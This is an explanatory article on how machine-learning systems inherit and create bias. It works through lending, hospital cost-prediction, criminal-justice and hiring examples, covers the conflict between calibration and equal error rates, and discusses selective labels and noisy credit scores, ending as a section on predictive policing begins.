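# How machine-learning systems take on bias from an unequal world and create new biases of their own

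## How models learn from records, and what counts as bias

Machine learning is a method of producing a computer program from examples, without anyone writing out its rules. An organisation supplies records of past cases and their outcomes, and software searches for a rule, called the model, that fits them. Given a new case, the model outputs a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Banks use models to judge loan applications, employers use them to sort job candidates, and many US states and localities use them in decisions about bail and parole. "Algorithmic bias" is the usual name for the ways such systems work badly for some people or wrong them. The worry is older than today's systems. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built one of the Bank of America's first computer systems in the 1950s, argued that computerised banking lets large institutions reinforce existing hierarchies, as Abeba Birhane recounts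 in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

### From old loans to new decisions

A lender might have records of 10,000 past loans. Each record lists features, which are facts about the borrower at the time of the application, such as income, savings, months in the current job and postcode. Each record also has a label, the outcome the model is to predict, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid.

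Training starts from arbitrary weights, numbers that fix how far each feature moves the prediction. For every old loan the model outputs a probability of default, p, and the software compares it with the label, y. One simple penalty is the squared gap between them. A prediction of 0.3 costs 0.49 if the borrower defaulted and 0.09 if the borrower repaid. The software averages the penalty over all n loans,

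average error = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers that average. It repeats this until further shifts bring little improvement. The lender then tries the model on loans it had held back from training, to check that the rule works on cases outside the examples.

This procedure counts each loan's error equally, whoever the borrower is. Suppose that 90% of the old loans went to group A and 10% to group B. The average error is then 0.9 times A's error plus 0.1 times B's. An adjustment that lowers A's error by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.08 changes the average by −0.009 + 0.008 = −0.001, a small improvement, so training keeps it. Birhane lists this among the ways that training, and not only the data, can produce bias. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, makes the general point that a system can be highly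 accurate on average and still fail particular groups. His example is a credit model that maximises profit but denies loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because the records reflect the effects of redlining, the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods.

The model outputs a score, which cannot quite be right or wrong about one person. A score of 0.3 is accurate if about three in ten applicants with that score go on to default. *Algorithmic Fairness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same point about predictions of crime. To turn scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold. If a repaid loan earns $500 and a default loses $2,000, lending breaks even when the probability of default, p, satisfies 500 × (1 − p) = 2,000 × p. This gives p = 0.2, so the lender approves applicants who score below 0.2 and refuses the rest. The data alone cannot determine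 the threshold, because it depends on how much the lender minds refusing someone who would have repaid, compared with lending to someone who will not. Applicants may well weigh those two mistakes differently.

### Three meanings of one word

According to *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), writers on data science tend to use "bias" for any pattern they find problematic, and then add a word for its supposed source, such as "human", "historical" or "sampling". Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, look for what these uses have in common. They reject Danks and London's definition, "deviation from a standard", because it would make every crime a bias. Instead, they borrow the philosopher Thomas Kelly's idea that bias is the breaking of a symmetry that is relevant in the context. A coin that lands heads more often than tails is biased in this sense, even though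 nobody has been wronged. They also point out that a system can break one such symmetry and keep the others.

In lending, the three most important meanings of "bias" are systematic error in an estimate, unequal error between groups, and unjust disadvantage. A model can have any one of these without the other two.

In statistics, bias means systematic error. Suppose the 10,000 loans date from a recession and the economy has since improved, so the model overstates everyone's chance of default by five percentage points. Suppose also that groups A and B have the same spread of incomes, savings and work histories. The lender then turns away some people who would have repaid, in equal proportion from both groups. The estimate is biased, but neither group is worse off than the other. Statisticians sometimes accept such an error on purpose, because a simple model may miss in a consistent direction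 but vary so much less from one batch of records to the next that it is more accurate overall.

A model can have unequal error across groups even if it has no systematic error. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 10% and 40%, and both are exactly right in both groups. The groups differ only in how many members get each score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
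| Score of 10% (below the threshold) | 800 | 400 |
| Score of 40% (above the threshold) | 200 | 600 |
| Would default | 160 | 280 |
| Would repay | 840 | 720 |
| Would repay, but score 40% | 120 (14% of those who would repay) | 360 (50%) |
| Would default, but score 10% | 80 (50% of those who would default) | 40 (14%) |

The model gives the high-risk score to half of group B's reliable payers, compared with one in seven of group A's. These are the groups' false positive rates, meaning the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the model marks as having it. The gap comes from the different base rates, since 16% of group A and 28% of group B would default.

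In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. By another measure COMPAS treated the groups equally, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, then showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no tool can treat them equally by both measures unless it predicts perfectly.

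Whether unequal error rates hurt anyone depends on how the lender uses the scores. If it refuses loans based on them, group B's reliable payers lose out. If it calls high-scoring customers to offer lower payments, some people get help they did not need because of false alarms, and those who lose out are the customers in group A who will default but get no call. If it only uses the scores to estimate how much money to set aside for bad debts, the unequal error rates do not affect any borrower.

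A model can put a group at an unjust disadvantage without making any errors. If a model predicted every default correctly, it would have no systematic error and no difference in error rates between groups, but Group B would still get fewer loans if more of its members defaulted. If they defaulted because earlier discrimination had left them with less savings, many people would call the result unjust. The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that a bank that acts on such facts compounds the earlier injustice, which gives it a moral reason not to do so, though other reasons can outweigh that one. Another philosopher, Eva, holds that fair scores must match each group's actual default rate, and that it would be unfair to score two groups alike if one were in fact riskier. A lender could accept both positions, because Eva's concerns the score and Hellman's concerns what the bank does with it.

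### Protected attributes, treatment, impact and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Machine-learning researchers also call it a "sensitive feature" or a "demographic attribute", by which they usually mean one column in a table of data. Andrus and Villeneuve, in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, object that a column leaves out most of what belonging to a group involves, which for Black Americans includes generations of oppression.

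Disparate treatment, or direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) applies the term to credit pricing when the protected attribute enters the decision directly. A clear example is a loan model that marks applicants down for their race.

Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination, occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives the example of an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma, in a place where fewer Black than white people have finished high school. This requirement can put Black applicants at a disadvantage even if the employer never thinks about race.

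Checking only outcomes, which are the concern of disparate impact, can miss disparate treatment, which concerns how decisions are made. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another. The two effects cancel, so approval rates are equal even though the model applies different logic to the two groups.

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Where housing is segregated, a model can infer a lot about applicants' race from their postcodes, even if the lender has deleted race from the records. Definitions differ on what a proxy requires beyond correlation. Under one definition, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely because it is correlated with the protected attribute. Postcode would not qualify in lending, because it also predicts repayment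 through its link to wealth and income. Under another definition, postcode does qualify, because it is correlated with race partly as a result of past housing discrimination.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Many of the current terms for how bias gets into a system come from two publications. The earlier is Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Friedman, Brok and colleagues (1996) summarise its framework in *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems*. Under this framework, technology is biased only if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. The recession model above would not qualify because its error is systematic but not unfair, and nor would a typing mistake that leads a lender to refuse one applicant a loan, which is unfair but not systematic. The framework classifies biases by their origin.

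Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that predate the system. It can enter a system without anyone intending it. For example, a 1987 study by Huff and Cooper found that designers of educational software sometimes unknowingly made programs that suited boys better than girls. Redlining in a lender's records is also preexisting bias.

Technical bias comes from a system's design, including the limits of its hardware and the need to turn qualities into quantities. Friedman and colleagues' example is a punch-card voting system whose layout and long written instructions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. A lender can introduce similar bias by measuring "steady work" as months in the current job, because that count can misjudge people who always have work but move between short contracts.

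Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, after its users or their society have changed. American educational games that reward competition disadvantage pupils from cultures that prize cooperation. A loan model that worked well for a town of salaried workers might become less accurate for applicants once half the town is self-employed.

The 1996 examples were voting machines, games and word processors, none of which learned from records. In a system that does learn, the categories overlap, because a technical choice such as which column to use as the label can carry an old prejudice into the model. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, therefore examined each step of building a model. The year before, they had given a plain version of the analysis to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law (Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony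 of Solon Barocas*). Their examples come from hiring, but each point where bias can enter has a counterpart in lending.

- The target. "Good employee" has to become something measurable, and each definition helps or harms different groups. A lender can define a bad loan as one missed payment, as a default within a year, or as a loan that made no profit.
- The labels. Past judgments may carry past prejudice. If managers gave disabled staff lower ratings for equal work, the model takes those ratings as the truth. A lender has the same problem if its label is a loan officer's opinion of the customer.
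- Data collection. An employer that rarely hired from a group has few examples of its members doing well. If the group's successful members have different credentials from the majority's, the model is unlikely to learn to value them.
- The features. The reputation of an applicant's university is cheap to record and says little about skill. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so a model that leans on reputation will overlook more of their able candidates. Better information exists, but it costs money.
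- Proxies. Evolv, a company that predicted how long workers would stay, found that distance from home to work was one of its best predictors. It dropped the feature because residential segregation ties distance to race. Other companies kept it.
- Masking. An employer or lender that wants to discriminate can search for an innocent-looking proxy and hide behind it.

Barocas and Selbst thought masking was the least pressing of these. They argued that discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little by elaborately disguising it. Ruha Benjamin, whose 2019 book is cited by Birhane, is less inclined to treat the harm as accidental. She holds that bias against racial minorities is often built in and passed off as progress or efficiency.

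In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst also divided the problems into models that are "not good enough" and models that are "too good". A lender can often fix the first kind with better data. Proxies belong to the second kind. Their predictions are accurate because the trait the employer or lender wants is unevenly spread in the world, so more data will not help and may make the pattern sharper.

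### Groups with a name and groups without one

Barocas and Selbst were writing about employment law, so the groups in their examples are the ones the law lists. Friedman and colleagues consider a wider range of groups. One of their cases is a voting machine that displayed its text too high for short people to read. Short voters are more often women, especially elderly women, so that group overlaps with protected ones, though other groups may not.

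The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on algorithmic fairness gives the example of a lender whose records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted. A model trained on these records learns to give applicants with that name lower scores. If the name correlates with race, and race with repayment, the model has reproduced an existing inequality. If the pattern is purely an accident of the data, the model has put people at a disadvantage whom nobody had singled out before. These people form an algorithmic group, which is a set of people whom a model treats alike but who are neither a protected group nor a proxy for one. A model can also give lower scores to people who share a combination of six features that no one has ever thought of as describing a kind of person, which is harder to notice than a first name.

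Bias against groups that society already disadvantages has causes that historians and economists can study, and an auditor with the right data can test for it by comparing one group with another. Most technical methods for measuring fairness work this way and, as Andrus and Villeneuve note, need demographic data. Those data don't record who belongs to an algorithmic group, so a lender could pass every comparison by race, sex and age and still refuse the same reliable payers. Philosophers also disagree about whether such refusals are discrimination. Some hold that any trait can be a ground of discrimination. Others require a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how its members are treated across many areas of life. On their view, refusing people who happen to be called Jamila may be a costly mistake but is not discrimination.

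## When the recorded outcome is the wrong measure

A lender can look up whether a borrower repaid, but many organisations want to predict something that nobody records, such as how ill a patient is, whether a defendant will commit a crime, or how good an applicant would be at the job. They train the model on the closest thing in their records, which might be the patient's bills, the defendant's arrests or a manager's rating. Label bias occurs when the gap between the recorded outcome and the outcome that matters differs between groups.

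### How the error survives training

Any recorded label can be split into two parts:

recorded outcome = true outcome + error.

Random error in the recorded outcome does little lasting harm if it averages zero in every group, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out over enough records. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses "label noise" for generic disagreement of this kind and "label bias" only for systematic errors tied to a particular group, annotator, tool or protocol.

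Errors that depend on the group do not cancel. For people who share the same features, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average of their recorded labels, so

best prediction = average true outcome + average error.

More records give a more exact estimate of this sum, and a more flexible model can capture more closely which people the error affects. Neither removes the error, because the data don't separate it from the true outcome. Testing the model on held-back records doesn't help either, because their labels contain the same error and a model scores higher by reproducing it.

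Suppose a hospital runs a programme of extra care and admits patients whose predicted cost is 7 or more. Groups A and B have the same medical needs. In group A, each patient's cost equals their need, but patients in group B see doctors less often and their cost is only 0.7 times their need.

| Medical need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B | Who gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | Neither |
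| 7 | 7 | 4.9 | A only |
| 9 | 9 | 6.3 | A only |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | Both |

Patients in group A get a place at a need of 7, but patients in group B get one only at 10. Those in group B with a need between 7 and 10 miss out, though they are sicker than some of the group A patients who get in. This can happen even if the hospital doesn't record who belongs to which group, because the model can use last year's bills, which are lower for group B in the same proportion. The harm depends on the features as well as the label, since a model given only test results that measured need, and nothing that separated the groups, would give equally sick patients the same score.

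Adding a fairness rule to training may not help, because most such rules compare the model's predictions with the same faulty label. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations of lending with biased labels. Requiring equal approval rates removed the gaps between groups in one set-up, but only because the simulated bias was a uniform shift. Every other fairness rule failed, whatever form the bias took.

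### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case comes from American hospitals. Many run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra nurses and appointments, and use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) could examine how one of the most widely used tools worked because they had its inputs, its scores, the outcome it was trained to predict and data on the patients' later health.

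The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software used one year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for the programme. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

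At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Recorded diagnoses can undercount illness in people who get worse care, a problem that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes in medical data generally. But blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

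At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the software looked fair when judged by cost, the outcome it was trained to predict. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice. They cite a trial in which Black patients, randomly assigned to Black or white doctors, took up more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

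The researchers then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. "Avoidable cost" in the table means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
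| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%. The study's better-known figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, raising the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what changing what a model predicts can achieve, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance, and moved only Black patients up.

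The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the researchers and the company were planning to add a measure of health to a later version.

Later work has looked at what to do when nobody has a better label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, used a synthetic copy of the hospital data and kept cost as the label, but removed past costs and demographic features, which cut the number of features from 150 to 128. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating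 Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a metric, AEquity, for comparing possible labels before building the full model. It worked on a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data.

In 2020 the US Congress requested a federal review of health algorithms that use race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' needs. But researchers still often measure health by spending or by how often people use services, as *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* points out.

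### Arrests and past hires

A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial wants to know the chance that the defendant will commit a new crime, but most risk tools predict the chance of a new arrest. The law review article *Bias In, Bias Out* (Mayson, 2019) shows how much the two can differ. In 2017, American police forces cleared only 45.6% of violent offences and 17.6% of property offences by arrest. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest Black people for it much more often. Two defendants who are equally likely to offend can therefore have different chances of arrest, and the tool will score them differently.

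Adding a feature can make this worse. Suppose two people have three past arrests each, and one of them lives where police patrol heavily. It takes fewer offences to collect three arrests there, so that person has probably offended less. But heavy policing also makes the next arrest more likely, so a model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will correctly raise that person's score, which makes the score a worse guide to crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, a feature does harm if, among people who are alike in every other recorded respect, it is associated with more of the recorded outcome and less of the true one, or the reverse.

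Researchers who evaluate these tools also usually have only arrests to check the predictions against. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examines how this biases the evaluations. Where police use such predictions to plan patrols, the predictions also affect whom they arrest next.

Records of past employees have a similar weakness as a measure of merit, because managers' ratings and references can both carry prejudice into a model. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, previous employers judge women's absences more harshly than men's, so their references understate how reliable the women were.

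The direction of the error depends on which outcome the employer records. If prejudiced managers hired only women who were far better than the men they hired, a model trained to predict who was hired would copy the prejudice. A model trained to predict performance after hiring might favour women, because the few women in the records did so well. The economics paper *Bias In, Bias Out? Evaluating the Folk Wisdom* (2019) calls the second result "bias reversal" and shows that the outcome depends both on the label and on how earlier decisions shaped the data.

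### Why the records cannot settle it

If one group has more recorded arrests than another, the difference might come from policing, from offending, or from both. The records alone cannot show which. Here are two imaginary cities:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First city: people who offend | 40% | 40% |
| First city: offenders whom police arrest | 25% | 50% |
| **First city: recorded arrests** | **10%** | **20%** |
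| Second city: people who offend | 20% | 40% |
| Second city: offenders whom police arrest | 50% | 50% |
| **Second city: recorded arrests** | **10%** | **20%** |

The two cities could have identical arrest files. If a model gives group B higher scores, it has picked up a difference in policing in the first city and a difference in behaviour in the second. Any method that uses only the files must give the same answer for both cities, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

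Only evidence from outside the records can show whether a recorded difference reflects a real one. Obermeyer and colleagues had laboratory tests. For speeding, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used the movement of people's phones to estimate how fast they drove. It found that the number of tickets still differed between neighbourhoods after allowing for actual speeding. Nobody has a comparable measure for most crime, so when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their argument on 25,918 felony cases, they had to simulate who reoffended. Including the location of the arrest helped or hurt the predictions depending on what they assumed about the link between neighbourhood and crime.

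Violent crime is the most disputed case. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp, who study risk assessment, think the racial gap in arrests for violence reflects a gap in offending, not enforcement. Mayson takes no position but insists that people state which explanation they assume, because each calls for a different remedy. Officials should correct distorted records or stop using them, but changing accurate ones would introduce errors. As of May 2026, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* still described mitigating label bias without knowing the true labels as an unmet need.

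### Accurate labels in an unequal world

When the labels are right, as a lender's records of default often are, a defender of the model can argue that its predictions only reflect an unequal world, and that anyone who dislikes them should change the world. Mayson accepts much of this. She argues that all prediction reflects the past, so if an event happened more often to Black people in the records, any accurate method will predict it more often for them. She attributes such differences to segregation and the denial of resources, not to an inborn tendency to crime.

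She is also sceptical of the usual remedies. Dropping features that correlate with race cannot remove a real difference in rates without making the tool less accurate. Adjusting the scores to hide the difference makes the tool miss more crimes by members of the higher-rate group. Most crime happens within racial groups, so the victims will often belong to that group too. She proposes changing what officials do with a high score, which could mean offering the person support instead of detention. Where no fair record of serious crime exists, she thinks they should not try to predict it.

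Two further arguments explain why acting on an accurate score can be wrong.

Hellman (2023), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, distinguishes data that past injustice has made inaccurate from accurate data about differences that injustice has caused. Better measurement helps with inaccurate data, but not with real differences such as a low income that results from unequal pay. Hellman argues that a lender acting on such a difference compounds the injustice if it both adds to the harm the injustice did and acts because of the injustice or its effects. A life insurer that charges a woman more because her husband beat her meets both conditions. A shopkeeper who opens next door to a rival weakened by a robbery adds to the rival's losses, but compounds the robbery only if the rival's weakness was the reason for opening.

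In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that disadvantage that follows lines such as race and sex matters because of its future effects, whatever its origin. When disadvantage follows race, employers start to treat race as a sign of skill, and people who expect rejection have less reason to train, which makes the sign more reliable. Where friends and neighbours are mostly of one race, one person's bad luck also spreads to others. Choosing people by accurate predictions reinforces this pattern, and would do so even if an employer picked the best workers without a single mistake. Real predictions are even worse for disadvantaged groups, because their best members tend to look less like past successes and are harder to spot.

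Eidelson doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. He imagines an employer who rejects a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa because of a generalisation about Black applicants. She has suffered little racial injustice, and the decision does not compound any, yet it seems wrong in much the same way. He also points to minimum height rules for prison guards, which exclude many women. The height difference between men and women does not result from injustice, so, as Hellman acknowledges, her principle does not explain what is wrong with such rules.

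Eidelson's own argument, from patterned inequality, has gaps in other places. Hellman's can protect someone whom a parole model marks down for having been abused as a child. Eidelson's protects that person only if survivors of abuse are a socially salient group, though he recognises a weaker, general reason not to burden people who are already badly off. His argument also depends on results. If easier mortgages left many Black borrowers in foreclosure, it could favour the stricter lending rule, even with its larger racial gap. Both arguments concern what a decision-maker owes people even when the predictions are sound, and that is enough to answer the claim that accuracy settles the matter.

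### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The COMPAS dispute involved a conflict between two tests of fairness. Calibration requires a score to correspond to the same risk in every group, while the other test requires equal error rates across groups. The loan model with scores of 10% and 40% was calibrated, but its error rates were unequal because it gave the high score to 50% of group B's reliable payers and only 14% of group A's.

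To bring group B's figure down to 14%, the lender would have to move 257 of the group's 360 high-scoring reliable payers to the low score. Then 240 of the 343 people left with the high score would default, so the high score would mean a 70% risk of default in group B and a 40% risk in group A.

No cleverer set of scores gets round this. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, which is 0.16 for A and 0.28 for B. If error rates are also equal, the people who will default have the same average score in both groups, r, and so do the people who will repay, s. This gives two equations:

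0.16r + 0.84s = 0.16

0.28r + 0.72s = 0.28

The only solution is r = 1 and s = 0. Everyone who will default must score 100% and everyone else must score zero, so the model has to predict perfectly. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hellman treats a difference in the balance of false positives and false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness, not as unfairness in itself, because base rates affect error rates. Calibration does not guarantee fairness. The hospital software was well calibrated for cost but badly calibrated for illness. Both tests compare predictions with the recorded label, so passing one is weak evidence of fairness if the label is wrong.

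### Models and the people they replace

A biased model may still be better than the person who used to decide. Mayson expects human predictions to be just as unequal as a model's, and compares giving up algorithms to swapping a precise mirror for a cloudy one. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) add that human decisions are so ambiguous that courts find it very hard to know whether anyone has discriminated.

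Eidelson cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who recounts findings that algorithms used in bail decisions predict which defendants will flee better than judges do, partly because judges give too much weight to the current charge. Failure to return to court is a better label than arrest because it does not depend on where police patrol. For the same reason, the finding does not carry over to predictions of crime. Researchers can also observe this outcome only for defendants whom a judge has released, which complicates any comparison between judge and model.

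In another study of bail, Albright examined judges who could depart from recommendations based on risk scores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they imposed cash bail against the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This supports the view that judges can be more biased than a tool. It also means that a tool does not remove judges' bias if they can choose when to overrule the tool.

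Doctors in the hospital study helped decide who joined the programme, and they could in principle have noticed that some patients were sicker than their scores implied. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of the software's scores. That difference could easily be due to chance. Administrative rules also affected who joined, so the doctors were not solely responsible for the result. If the same number of places had gone to the patients with the most active chronic conditions, as predicted by a retrained model, 29.2% of the group would have been Black.

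## Missing people and feedback loops

A set of records can be a poor guide even when every entry is correct, because of who is in it. Some groups have few records, and others have records that contain little information. Nobody records how a refused applicant would have done. Once a model is in use, its decisions also affect which records it learns from next.

### One cut-off for two groups

Suppose a college wants to use an entrance test to predict who will pass its course. In group A, everyone who scores 50 or more would pass and everyone below 50 would fail. Group B's schools give less practice in this kind of test, so its members would pass the course if they scored 40 or more. Scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The college once admitted everybody, so it has results for 900 students from A and 100 from B, and it fits a model to find the single cut-off that makes the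 fewest mistakes on those 1,000 records.

A cut-off of 50 produces no errors in group A and ten in group B, where the model rejects ten students between 40 and 50 who would pass. Lowering the cut-off to 49 would correct one of these errors but admit nine members of A who would fail. Each further point down would have the same effect, so the cut-off stays at 50. The model classifies 99% of the students correctly but rejects one in six of the members of B who would pass.

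Ten times as many records in the same proportions would give the same cut-off. Equal numbers don't solve the problem either. With 500 students from each group, every cut-off from 40 to 50 produces 50 mistakes, and the choice only changes how they are divided between the groups. The model can apply the right cut-off to each group only if it can tell the groups apart, through group membership or a feature such as the applicant's school. Even then, B's cut-off would be based on fewer examples. An average over 100 records has three times the random error of one over 900, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of records.

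Face analysis is the best-known real case. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify faces and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the gap to training sets that developers built from the faces easiest to find.

Training one model for two groups can widen the accuracy gap between them, even when the groups are the same size. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared the gap when each group has its own model, which reflects how hard each group is to predict, with the gap when both share one. In their mathematics, the gap could be larger with a shared model even when the groups were equal in size and the data had no misleading correlations. Stopping the training early or penalising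 large weights could reduce the excess, while a bigger model did not always help. The theory covers a simplified kind of neural network, and they caution that some mechanisms may differ in real ones.

### Noisier scores

A group can be well represented and still lose out because the information about each member is poor. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, using the anonymised credit files of 50 million consumers. The score was 7% to 9% worse at telling future defaulters from people who would repay when the mortgage applicants were minority or low-income. In their economic model of mortgage lending, the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants' scores.

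Random error doesn't lower a group's average score, so it may seem harmless. But a lender who knows that a score is noisy will give it less weight and lean more on what is typical of the group. If true creditworthiness and the noise both follow bell curves, the lender's best estimate is

estimate = group average + w × (score − group average),

where w is the variance of true creditworthiness divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Suppose groups A and B have the same average and the same spread of true creditworthiness, with a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2.2 in group B. Then w is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for A and 1/(1 + 4.84) = 0.17 for B.

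If the lender wants borrowers whose estimated creditworthiness is at least 0.5 above average, an applicant from A needs a score 1 point above average and an applicant from B needs 2.9. About 24% of A and 11% of B get loans, though 31% of each group actually meets the lender's standard. If the lender instead accepts estimates down to 0.5 below average, the effect reverses, and 76% of A and 89% of B get loans, because the noise makes bad risks in B harder to detect. Noise therefore hurts a group mainly when its average member would not qualify.

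The college could help group B with a separate cut-off. Blattner and Nelson tried similar fixes for credit: they trained a separate model for each group, and they gave minority borrowers more weight in a shared model. Neither did much to close the gap in accuracy, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of features. Credit files with few past loans, few years of history or only one type of account explained about half the gap. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders report defaults unevenly and that default is harder to predict in some groups.

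Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the scores equally precise would cut the difference in approval rates by up to half, in a simulation that holds everything else about the market fixed. The estimate doesn't address how anyone would add information to thin credit files, since people build a credit history by borrowing. Someone who is refused credit therefore has less information in their file the next time they apply, which makes another refusal more likely. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis".

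### The applicants whose outcome nobody sees

When a lender approves someone who then defaults, its records show the mistake and the next model can learn from it, but they don't show when it has refused someone who would have repaid. Data have *selective labels* when outcomes are known only for the people an earlier decision selected. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on this problem in credit, medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial audits. For instance, a hospital that seldom tests some kinds of patient for a disease has little evidence about how often those patients have it.

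Selective labels can also hide unfairness from an auditor. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans. The lender approves 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repay, so its records show the same repayment rate for both. Among the people it refused, 5 of A's 20 and 50 of B's 80 would have repaid. The lender has therefore turned away 5 of A's 77 reliable payers (6%) and 50 of B's 68 (74%). *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that several common measures of fairness miss any disparity among rejected people when they are calculated only from accepted ones.

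Some lenders train only on borrowers whose outcomes they know, which is called the "known good-bad" approach. Others use "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes by extrapolating from approved applicants or by giving more weight to those who resemble refused ones, as *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains. This works if approved and refused people with the same file are equally likely to repay. If a loan officer refused people because of something in the interview that was never recorded in the file, the assumption fails, and the lender can't detect this from its records.

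Better evidence comes from outside those records. Blattner and Nelson checked whether people who had failed to get a mortgage kept up payments on other debts, such as a car loan. They also used the fact that American banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending to local communities, which shows whether borrowers near the approval cutoff repay. A lender could create such evidence by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, though some would default. Language models that choose among options and learn from the results can have the same weakness, because they may settle on one option before trying the others enough.

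### Predictive policing

With selective labels, the gap in the data may persist for years without growing. In a feedback loop, each round of decisions shapes the data for the next, so an early error can grow.

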